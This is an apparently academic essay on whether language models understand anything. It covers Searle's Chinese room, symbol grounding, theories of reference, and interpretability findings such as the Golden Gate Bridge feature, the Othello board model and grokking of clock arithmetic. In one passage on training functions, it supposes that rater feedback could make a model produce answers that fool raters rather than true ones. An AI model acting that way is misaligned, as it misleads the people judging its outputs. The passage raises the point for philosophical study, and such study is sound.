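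Searle also argued that one man could do all the gym's calculations in sequence, so if he would not understand Chinese by doing them, neither does the network. Copeland finds this fallacious because the man only simulates the network, and he may lack something that the network has. Searle himself rightly insists that a simulation need not share the properties of what it simulates, as when a simulated rainstorm does not get anyone wet.

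Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, raises a different objection, about what the word "symbol" covers. In a traditional program, a symbol such as ELEPHANT is both what the program moves around and what stands for elephants. It has no internal structure that matters, so a programmer could rename it APPLE throughout and the program would run as before. Chalmers grants that Searle's argument has some force here, because it is hard to see how shuffling blank labels could give them meaning.

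In a neural network, computation and representation happen at different levels. The computation works on single units and connections, which need not stand for anything by themselves. A pattern of activity across many units stands for elephants, and its details matter because the network would stop working properly if someone swapped it with the pattern for dogs. Similar things also have similar patterns, which helps the network handle new examples. Chalmers therefore proposes a narrower premise, that syntax at one level is not enough for semantics at the same level. This premise fits the Chinese room, where the man handles the same characters whose meaning is in dispute, but it allows that patterns in a network could have meaning.

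Chalmers also argues that Searle's original premise is false, because brains have meaning even though they follow rules, namely the laws of physics. But Searle says only that following rules is not enough for meaning, so he can hold that the brain has meaning for some further reason, such as its chemistry. The distinction between levels is the stronger point, because it explains why a man might look at every number in a network without finding any meaning there, even if the network had some. It does not prove that a network's patterns mean anything, and Chalmers calls it a mystery how meaning could arise from low-level rules, in computers as in brains.

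Language models have both blank labels and patterns in Chalmers's sense. The number 66291 for the token "appiness" is a blank label, and engineers could have chosen another number before training without making any difference. The vectors that the model computes from such labels are patterns. A man working through a language model by hand would look up a few labels and spend nearly all his time multiplying and adding, so he would not be matching squiggles with squoggles in the way Searle described.

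### Do language models change the argument?

The writer Robert Wright thinks that they refute it. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he argues that language models connect words with meanings, which Searle said no program could do. Wright illustrates this with a small map of animals. The first coordinate measures how deadly an animal is and the second how fast, so that a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The distance from the rattlesnake to the scorpion is then

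√(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2

and the distance to the tiger is

√(2² + 7²) ≈ 7.3

so the map puts the rattlesnake closer to the scorpion. A real model's map has thousands of dimensions, and the model learns it from text without a programmer to label the axes. Wright says that a word's position captures much of what a person knows about its meaning, and that Searle's room contains nothing of the kind.

A defender of Searle answers that the map is still numbers handled by rule, and that Wright was the one who named its axes deadliness and speed. If the man in the room had a list pairing three Chinese symbols with (8, 3), (10, 10) and (5, 2), he could work out that the first is closer to the third than to the second, and even hand back the right symbol, without knowing that any of them stands for an animal.

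The defender is right that the map does not refute Searle, who allowed the room any program at all, including one that builds maps. But the reply has a cost, because nobody has written "deadly" or "fast" on the neurons in a brain either. If the brain's states are nevertheless about snakes, something other than labels must make them so, and it could be the way in which the states relate to one another and guide behaviour. A learned map has some of that too. (Wright adds that models with cameras also connect words to the things themselves.)

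Wright defines understanding as using structures that work like the ones understanding depends on in the human brain. On this definition, the map is good evidence that models have part of what understanding requires. Searle would reject the definition because it makes understanding a matter of how a system processes information, which he denied.

### Sixty-three thousand years for one token

The size of language models raises a separate doubt, about whether we can imagine the room at all. To produce one token, a model with a trillion weights multiplies by each weight about once and adds the result to a running total, which makes roughly 2 trillion operations. A man who did one operation a second without ever stopping would need

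2,000,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds a year ≈ 63,000 years

If the man in Searle's room had started computing a reply by hand when our species appeared, some 300,000 years ago, he would now be working on the fifth token. A reply of a hundred tokens would take him over six million years. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but even with a tenth of them he would need 6,300 years per token. Searle's answer to the systems reply also requires him to memorize all the weights, which would fill a billion pages at a thousand numbers a page.

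People who imagine the Chinese room probably picture a man working with some books for an afternoon. It seems obvious that nothing in this scene understands Chinese, but the scene has almost nothing in common with the real calculation. A computer that writes 50 tokens a second is 10¹⁴ times faster than the man, a difference about as large as the one in frequency between a magnet waved by hand and visible light.

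Daniel Dennett held that speed is essential to intelligence, since a creature that thinks too slowly to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent in practice. Tim Maudlin answered that slowness is compatible with thought, and he seems to be right about understanding. A chemist who took a year over every answer might still understand chemistry, and we would not stop understanding English if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker makes the more useful point that slowing a process down can make us fail to recognise it.

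After 63,000 years, the man in Searle's room would still know that he understood no Chinese. But the scale does weaken the inference that the whole system doesn't understand it either, because we have to judge the system from outside, and nobody has experience of anything like it. The scale also gives us no reason to think that the system does understand, since a billion pages of random numbers would be just as hard to imagine and would understand nothing.

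### The causal powers of brains

Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines that think. He attributed this ability to their causal powers, meaning what their biology enables them to bring about. For example, one kind of thirst arises when a substance called angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain. Searle regarded understanding as a biological product too, like milk or the sugar that plants make by photosynthesis. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulation of digestion to digest a pizza.

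Searle held that another system could understand if its causal powers were at least equal to the brain's, just as an electric engine needs at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. He allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might understand, and perhaps even a machine made of silicon, but not just by running a program. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that Searle limited his doubts about conscious AI to standard twentieth-century kinds of computer. These concessions do little to support the claim that today's language models understand, because the models are programs that run on digital chips.

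The main objection is that Searle does not say which causal powers matter. Engineers can compare two engines by measuring their output, but Searle rejects behaviour as a test of understanding and offers no other, so nobody can check whether a chip has the powers it needs. Pinker suggests that the powers that matter lie in the pattern of connections between neurons, which carries out the information processing. If so, a computer could have them too. Searle later tied meaning to consciousness, which narrows down what he had in mind but does not make it easier to detect.

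Searle's view has odd consequences, as an example by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn shows. Surgeons replace the neurons in your brain one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. You go on talking as before, but if Searle is right, at some stage you stop meaning anything by it. No one would notice, and you would still insist that you understood every word. Searle could accept that, but he would need to say which neuron, or which property of neurons, made the difference.

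His comparison with digestion also assumes that understanding is something a program can simulate but not produce. A simulated storm makes nothing wet because being wet depends on water. An artificial heart, however, does pump blood, and a proof is a proof whether a person or a computer wrote it. A program that copies the pattern of understanding well enough would therefore understand if understanding resembles proving a theorem, but not if it resembles digestion.

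### What this means for the Turing-style argument

According to the constitutive version, anything able to explain chemistry and solve new problems in it understands chemistry. In the Chinese room, those abilities belong to the whole system rather than to the man inside it. Even after he has memorised the rules, he can give perfect answers in Chinese about why ammonia is polar but cannot explain it when asked in English. The room is therefore a counterexample only if the system as a whole understands nothing, which is the point in dispute. Block's table of stored replies is a better counterexample, because it is easier to agree that nothing in it understands.

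Against the evidential version, the argument cannot show that a model's success has a better explanation than understanding. Searle would say that the program explains everything, so understanding is superfluous. But the firing of neurons also explains everything that a chemist says, and we do not conclude that the chemist understands nothing. The argument can, however, limit how confident we should become. Let s be the probability that Searle's third premise is true. If it is true, a language model almost certainly understands nothing, however good its answers, so

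P(the model understands) ≤ 1 − s, approximately

Someone who gives the premise a 30 percent chance of being true should therefore be at most about 70 percent sure that a model understands chemistry. Better exam results cannot raise that limit, because Searle assumed that the right program would pass.

The parity version of the argument requires critics to name a relevant difference between people and models, and Searle's answer is that people have brains with the right causal powers. This is more than prejudice, since he would apply the same standard to Martians. But until someone specifies those powers, nobody can show that a model lacks them or that understanding requires them, so his defenders have only identified where a relevant difference might be found.

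## Can words learned from text be about anything?

Searle's argument covers every program, including one that controls a robot. A narrower objection concerns models trained only on text. According to this objection, such a model's words are not about strawberries or ammonia because the model has had no contact with either. If so, it cannot understand chemistry, because nothing it writes is about chemicals. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. The simplest case is reference, such as the relation between the word "Paris" and the city.

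### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell his example in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, so every entry leads only to other entries. Harnad was writing about traditional programs, and unlike Searle he thought the problem had a solution. He proposed connecting the symbols to representations of sensory input, and hoped that neural networks could supply those representations. But a neural network that learns only from text seems to have the same problem, with vectors in place of words.

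The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it becomes good at predicting the replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well. When she describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, it can tell her that it is a great idea, because such replies have followed similar messages before. Then a bear attacks her. She grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

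Language models can answer questions of this kind, as Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023. This does not quite refute the story, because the octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a model has read a great deal about bears. But it does mean that we can't always tell from the answers that a system has had no contact with bears. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the islanders never notice the octopus. In this version, its messages are as useful as a person's, and the only remaining question is whether they mean anything.

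In a 2021 paper largely about the costs and biases of large models, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the objection its best-known name. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability without reference to what they mean. The phrase suggests both that a model repeats what it has read and that its words are meaningless. These charges are separate, because a model could write something entirely new that meant nothing, and a real parrot could learn to repeat a true sentence.

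### What conversation leaves out

Two older arguments raise the same doubt about Turing's own test. In "Brains in a Vat" (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never had anything to do with him. Putnam then described a Turing test for reference, in which one talks to an unknown partner to find out whether its words refer to things as ours do. He thought a machine could pass and still refer to nothing. Without eyes or hands, it could talk beautifully about apples but not recognise one, and two such machines could go on chatting even if the rest of the world disappeared. The machine's programmers had seen apples, but Putnam thought this connection too weak, because the machine would talk exactly the same way if all apples ceased to exist.

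Donald Davidson's "Turing's Test" (1990) argues that conversation alone cannot show what a machine's words mean, or whether they mean anything. Davidson was willing to judge a machine by what can be observed from the outside, but thought that Turing's interrogator observes too little. To learn what a stranger's words mean, we notice what the stranger is looking at or doing while saying them. Someone who reads the typed message "It's raining" cannot tell whether rain had anything to do with it.

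Davidson's argument allows for better evidence, such as watching the machine deal with objects. Putnam's requires an ability to recognise the things one talks about, which people often lack too. Most of us could not recognise enriched uranium, yet we can talk about it. Putnam had himself pointed out in the 1970s that he could not tell an elm from a beech, although he used the words for different trees.

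### Names with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use cases like the elm to defend language models. A student called Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads in a very short article that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. When he texts this to a friend, his claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that result. The claim is still about Peano, even though Luke's only real belief about him fits Gödel instead. Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from people who had picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Ants that happened to form the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing, because no such chain leads to their pattern.

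This theory is a form of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. If it is right, the objection from text leaves out where the text came from. The word "Peano" in a model's training data has the same history as the one in Luke's article. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model needs to belong to a community that uses the name, but doesn't need to have met Peano or know anything true about him. They leave open whether the model does belong to such a community.

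They add the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. But we may accept this because we assume that Izzy, being human, wants to get out and means what he writes.

Saul Kripke, who developed the idea of the chain, did require that a person who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the people it came from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, my word no longer refers to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from this requirement that a model's words mean nothing, because models have no intentions of the right kind. Intentions help to determine what words mean. Suppose that Sita sees a baseball bat in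 a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to mean the baseball bat, but what she said is false, because she meant the animal.

The example of Sita is convincing, but the case against models is weaker. One argument is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning the word has, but that is true only of the starting vector, which attention then adjusts. Another is that training teaches a model only to predict tokens, so any intentions it had would be about tokens. This comes close to the redescription fallacy. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also require little of people, since Sita need not think about conventions or communication as long as her thought about the animal explains what she says. Whether anything similar happens inside a model depends on how it works, and knowing how it was trained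 does not settle the question.

Millière and Buckner describe ways to do without the speaker's intention. Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of that intention, because engineers build models to continue the patterns of past usage. Pepp holds that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a reference. Lederman and Mahowald compare models to libraries, whose books mean something because people wrote them. This comparison has trouble explaining new names. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and give its parts names that have no earlier use to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond that we may credit a model with intentions if doing so best explains its behaviour.

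### Meaning as a place among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends mainly on reference. We understand "justice" even though it has no obvious object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" even though no such machine can exist. Even "postage stamp" seems to get its meaning from something other than reference. We would still call something a stamp if it were made of clear glass or larger than a house, as long as someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On their view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" is largely its place among concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. Similarly, the equation F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately.

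A model could learn such relations from text, because people wrote the text with those concepts in mind. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon. They also cite experiments in which models trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, with similar colours close together. They accept that such a model would lack some of what a person has. For example, it would not know what a coconut looks like, so it could not pick one out from a row of objects. They think it could still have a concept of a coconut with that part missing, just as people had a concept of water before they knew it was H₂O.

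One difficulty is that the same pattern of relations can fit different things. For example, six colours can be arranged in a circle, with red next to orange, then yellow, green, blue, purple and back to red. If a model has learned only which colours are neighbours, it could match the six names to the six colours in twelve ways, because the circle can be turned to six positions and flipped over in each. Fixing which colour "red" refers to leaves two ways, and also fixing "orange" leaves one. Real colours are less symmetrical, and a model can learn from text that yellow is lighter than blue and that blood is red. But "lighter" and "blood" are also words, so at least a few of the model's concepts seem to need a connection to the world other than text.

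Words may need very few connections to the world to be about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a few colour words with the codes computer screens use for them, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. The model could then supply codes for colours not in the examples. The codes are text too, but a screen turns them into coloured light, so a correct answer would produce the right colour.

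Millière and Buckner mention two further objections to conceptual role theory. If every concept gets its meaning from all the others, learning one new fact might change the meaning of everything a person says. In the philosopher Ned Block's version of the theory, a concept's role includes its links to perception and action as well as to other concepts, so a text-only model would have only part of the role.

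### When is a state supposed to match the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a direct connection between a model's inner states and the world. They start from theories about how brain states come to be about things. A representation must be able to be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because smoke cannot be wrong about fire. Many philosophers explain how a state can be wrong by appealing to its function. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex fire when an edge is in view, and evolution preserved them because they did so. Their function is therefore to detect edges, and a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

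A text-only model carries information about strawberries indirectly, since strawberries affect what people write and the writing affects the model. But predicting the next token seems to give the model's states a function that concerns only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can supply a function that concerns the world, because human raters rank the model's answers partly by whether they are true. This training strengthens the inner states that help to produce true answers. On this account, those states have the function of matching the world, so a false answer misrepresents the world as well as being one the raters would dislike.

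It is hard to say exactly which function the training has selected. Millière and Buckner describe the same problem for a frog whose brain reacts to flies and sometimes to bees. When the frog reacts to a bee, it may have mistaken the bee for a fly, or it may have correctly detected "a fly or a bee". Raters reward true answers, but also false ones that fool them, so a model's states may have the function of producing convincing answers rather than true ones. Training on programs that must run is a better case for the theory, because the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

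### What three speakers mean by "red"

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether a being needs senses to think. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or mental images, and argues that we should accept that such a being is possible unless we find a reason not to. One reason might be that all concepts come from perception, but Chalmers finds this much less plausible for "two" than for "red". He calls his case a brisk overview, and it depends on how far one trusts imagination, since a sceptic could say that he has imagined a machine that calculates without thinking.

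Chalmers's pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", however. It would resemble Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows everything about the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. If the thinker could also read and write, it could still learn to use the word knowledgeably.

We can compare a model trained only on text with a sighted person and a person blind from birth:

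| Theory | Sighted person | Person blind from birth | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of use fixes reference | "Red" refers to red | "Red" refers to red | "Red" refers to red, if the model belongs to the community |
| Reference also needs the right intention | "Red" refers to red | "Red" refers to red | No reference without such an intention |
| Meaning is conceptual role | Full role, including the look of red | Most of the role | The part that text reveals |
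| Training or evolution gives states their function | Visual states with the function of detecting red | States that learning from others has connected with red | Possibly, if training rewarded true answers about colour |
| Full grasp needs experience of the colour | Full grasp | Partial grasp | Partial grasp at most |

People blind from birth can understand a good deal about colour. In "Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults" (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that blind participants agreed less than sighted ones about the colours of particular things, but that the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two lemons to be the same colour but thought two cars might differ. Both could explain that a lemon's colour comes from the kind of thing it is, while people choose the colour of a car. This is understanding in the sense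 of grasping how things depend on one another, and the blind participants could not have got it from seeing colours.

It is difficult to argue that a model's "red" is empty simply because the model has never seen red, since the same argument would make the word empty for a person born blind. But a blind person has held a lemon and ridden in a car, so they can connect colour words to many concepts they acquired through other senses. A text-only model has no such concepts. The comparison therefore shows only that a speaker can do without one sense. The claim that a thinker could do without all of them depends on Chalmers's more speculative argument.

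### From colours to numbers

Perception seems to matter much less in number theory. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, one can multiply together any finite list of primes and add one. For 2, 3, 5 and 7 the result is 211, which leaves a remainder of one when divided by any of the four, so it must have a prime factor that is not on the list. The proof doesn't depend on how anything looks or sounds. It would also be odd to require a chain of use linking the word "seven" back to the number, since on most views numbers don't cause anything, and mathematicians have had no more contact with them than models have.

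The relations among the numbers also fix which is which, unlike those in the circle of colours. Peano's axioms describe a sequence in which every number has a next one and only zero has nothing before it. Turning or flipping this sequence would move zero from the start. Zero must come first, then one, then two, so each number has a place that no other could fill. (Logicians have raised subtler doubts about whether axioms can single out the numbers, but these apply equally to people.) A model can also check a claim about numbers directly. If it has read that 91 is prime, it can find the error by multiplying 7 by 13.

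The senses can still help a person arrive at an understanding. Chalmers notes that mental pictures sometimes improve people's performance in mathematics, and a number theorist may well find an idea by drawing a diagram. But a mathematician who never draws anything can understand the same idea.

Chemistry falls somewhere in between. A model that has never smelled ammonia lacks something a chemist knows, but explaining why the molecule is polar requires its shape, not its smell. Chalmers suspects that part of our concept of space comes from perception, but thinks a being without senses could still have a mathematical concept of space. Angles and distances are enough to work out which side of a molecule carries more charge.

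### Cameras, tools and consequences

Many models now take in images and sound as well as text, and software lets them act. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a post about their paper that multiple kinds of input and tool use have become more common since 2023. A model with a camera can pick out the coconut, which the octopus would have failed to do, and its description of a scene changes when the scene does. Putnam's complaint that a machine would keep talking about apples even if all the apples disappeared no longer applies so easily.

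Images do not settle what the model's states are about, though. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect the word "dog" with the sight and sound of dogs. But it would still have learned from recordings, and connecting one representation with another doesn't explain how either comes to be about dogs. They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

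Training on images may also improve a model's skills less than one would expect. Chalmers reports that versions of GPT-4 trained with and without images had very similar scores on standard examinations, and that models trained only on text arrange colours and directions much as models trained with images do. GPT-4 is old and those exams were mostly verbal, so the comparison is weak evidence about tasks such as guiding a robot.

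Acting makes a bigger difference than seeing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt what they do. Suppose a model working as a programmer tries to open a file called "results" and gets an error message because someone has deleted it. The model looks for a copy and restores the file. Its word "results" is now connected to a particular thing, which affects the model and which the model can change. An observer can also compare the model's words with what happens to the file, which is the kind of evidence Davidson found lacking in the Turing test.

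The connection has limits. An agent retains what it learned from the missing file only as long as it has a record of the episode, unless developers use such episodes to train the model further. Working with files also doesn't put an agent in contact with lemons. Chen and colleagues point out that some agents act in virtual environments, where the right kind of contact would be with virtual objects. Anyone who thinks that understanding a subject requires contact with it should therefore judge each subject separately. By this standard, a programming agent has a better claim to understand software than to understand ammonia, unless it also runs laboratory experiments with ammonia.

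### Referring without understanding

Even a complete answer to Harnad's problem would not show that models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what successful reference is worth if it is not evidence of understanding. Reference alone is worth little, since Luke refers to Peano while understanding nothing about him, and a photocopy of Luke's message would refer to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words may refer, not that the model itself refers to something by using them.

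Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex from conversations with him. Conversations with a different Alex, whom the program has never met, would have left it in exactly the same state. We may want to say that it understands the first Alex and not the second. If so, the difference lies in the program's history, because it would give the same answers about either of them. How well it understands the first Alex depends on other things, such as whether it can tell what would upset him and why.

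Someone can also understand a theory whose central word refers to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. A historian can grasp how the parts of that theory fit together and say what a chemist of the time would have expected if a candle burned in a sealed jar, but this does not amount to understanding burning. To understand burning or ammonia, rather than just a theory, a person must have thoughts that are about the real thing and get enough of it right. This is why reference matters to the Turing-style argument. If the word "ammonia" in a model's output did not refer to ammonia, the model's explanation of why the molecule is polar would be neither true nor false, however useful a chemist found it.

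## Is it only predicting the next word, or is there more inside?

Even if "ammonia" in a model's output refers to ammonia, a critic can say that the model explains nothing, because it just predicts the next word. On this view, the model writes a correct sentence about the molecule's shape only because chemistry books contained similar ones. This objection is about what happens between the question and the answer, which researchers can partly check because they can read and change any number in the network while it runs.

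### The trouble with "just"

Language models do predict tokens, and the dispute is over whether that is all they do. Dismissing a model as only a next-token predictor is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, and it would be a mistake even about a base model, because there is more than one way to predict. A program can predict by counting, writing "dog" after "The best pet is a" if "dog" has followed that phrase more often than "cat" has. But counting doesn't help with a phrase that has never occurred, and most long phrases never have. The surest way to predict what follows "4,817 plus 2,956 equals" is to add. We can't tell from a model's task alone whether it adds or uses a method that takes less computation.

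Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use Scott Aaronson's mocking name, "Justaism", for the dismissal of LLMs as "just" next-word predictors. They parody it by calling human beings "just next-child producers", since natural selection favored our ancestors only for leaving descendants. Nobody concludes from this that people cannot think. A simple objective can produce a complicated system if complexity helps achieve the objective. Some theories of the brain even treat prediction as its basic task, so if predicting ruled out thinking, it might rule out human thinking too.

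Hussain and colleagues partly acknowledge the parody's limits. Our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than any collection of text, and competition for food and mates may have favoured thought more strongly than predicting tokens does. Natural selection also produced moss, which reproduces successfully without thinking. The comparison therefore shows that a simple objective doesn't settle whether a system understands. A critic who wants to settle it has to say what is happening inside the model instead of understanding, and the usual answer is a mass of shallow statistics about words.

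### Reading and changing a network's activity

Suppose a model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". To find out whether its vectors carry the information that the subject is plural, researchers collect vectors from many sentences, label each one singular or plural, and train a small separate program to tell them apart. This program is called a probe. The simplest kind computes

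score = w · x + b

where x is the model's vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. A positive score means plural. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the idea. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the vector (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe reads it as plural. The vector (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which is singular. Moving a vector in the direction of w raises its score, which is why researchers speak of a feature as a direction.

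A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the vector and let the model continue. Subtracting w from (3, 1) gives (1, 2), which scores −1. If the model now writes "is", it was relying on that direction. Millière and Buckner report that erasing information about grammatical number makes models worse at choosing the verb. They add that the same method can diagnose mistakes. If a model wrongly writes "are" while the probe reads "plural", and correcting the vector also corrects the verb, then the model had misrepresented the subject as plural.

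The feature must also be specific. A probe trained to detect politicians may instead detect people in general if the contrasting examples include no people.

Finding features is harder when nobody knows which ones to look for, because a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units. Their directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one slightly activates others. Researchers call the packing "superposition" and the side effect "interference". To separate the features, they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert each of the layer's vectors into a much longer list in which only a few entries may be active at once. Then they look at which texts activate each entry. Beckmann and Queloz warn that researchers still dispute how reliable the method is, since it may produce some of the features itself.

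### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge

Beckmann and Queloz sort what researchers have found into three levels of understanding. Conceptual understanding means connecting different descriptions of the same thing. Understanding the state of the world means connecting things with the facts about them, and principled understanding means grasping a rule that connects many facts.

Their main example of the first level comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder on it and found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature activated for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", for descriptions in other languages and for photographs. Similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco activated it only weakly, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge itself was in the text or picture. This suggests that the feature represents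 the Golden Gate Bridge in particular, rather than bridges or famous landmarks in general.

The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude ordinarily said it had no physical form when asked about it. With the feature turned up, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its towers and cables. It also brought conversations on any subject back to the bridge.

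A feature that responds to both a photograph of the bridge and a Japanese sentence about it is hard to reconcile with a model that only counts which words occur together, because the photograph and the sentence share no words. The intervention set the feature to ten times its maximum, a value that never occurs in normal use, so it shows that the feature can influence what Claude writes, but much less about what the feature does in an ordinary conversation. Recognising a thing under many descriptions is also only part of understanding it. Someone could recognise ammonia by its name, formula and smell without being able to explain anything about it.

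The same study found millions of other features, some quite abstract. One for transport infrastructure responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. Later work found a feature for eyes that responds to the colon in a typed smiley.

### Facts: a board the model never saw

A model that represents the bridge can store a fact about it as a connection between features. In the simplest case, a strong weight connects the feature for the bridge to one for being in San Francisco, so activating the first activates the second. Real models often use several routes at once. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of all sports, including football. A separate route from the name raises the score of basketball and lowers those of other sports, and the model adds the two effects to produce its answer.

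Fixed connections like these cannot keep track of a changing situation. To test whether a model could, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small one on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3, C5". In Othello, each player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the list doesn't directly show who owns a square. The researchers never gave the model a board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves. It did so even in games that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games, which the researchers had left out of its training.

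Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of all 64 squares from the model's vectors. Simple linear probes failed, but more powerful ones had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. A sceptic could still object that the model may not represent everything a powerful probe can extract from it. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a climate model, where an expert program could find jet streams in the output even though nothing in the model stands for a jet stream.

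Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes could read the board almost perfectly if the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Both teams also changed the model's internal representation of the board, for instance by flipping a disc, and the model then made moves that were legal only in the altered position.

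Li compared the model to a crow that sits outside a window, hears two friends call out their moves in a game, and starts to call out legal moves too. Someone then finds two kinds of seeds by the crow's perch, arranged to match the current position. If a person rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, the crow is using the seeds to choose its moves.

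The Othello model therefore has a world model in a modest sense. Something inside it has the structure of the board, and the model uses this to choose moves, though not consistently. Near the end of a game, it seems to rely less on this internal board and more on shortcuts. Other researchers found many local rules in the same network, including one that applies only after a move to A4 when certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that the model chooses moves by playing out future ones, as a person who plans ahead would.

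### A principle: adding on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock, so 9 + 7 = 4. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on the same kind of sum on a 113-hour clock, where 55 + 71 = 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The training data included some of them with their answers, but not the rule.

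At first the model memorised the training sums, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and one of them had discovered it earlier after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

Nanda's group examined the network and found that it had learned to add angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. This gives the remainder without dividing by 12, because a full turn ends where it began.

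The network does not handle angles directly. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which on a clock are the height of the hand's tip above the centre and its distance to the right. Two formulas from school trigonometry combine them:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 7, they are about −0.87 and −0.5. The formulas give

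cos(a + b) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5

sin(a + b) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

A point half a unit below the centre and 0.87 to the right is where the 4 is on a clock face.

The network then gives every possible answer a score, namely the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours also score well. On a clock with 113 hours, the numbers on either side of the right one would score more than 0.998. The network solves this by doing the calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds and adding the scores. Three are enough to show how this works for 9 + 7:

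| Possible answer | Normal speed | Double speed | Triple speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.37 |
| 8 or 12 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The faster circles separate neighbouring numbers better but produce false peaks, such as the one at 10 on the second circle. Since the false peaks fall in different places, only the right answer scores high on every circle.

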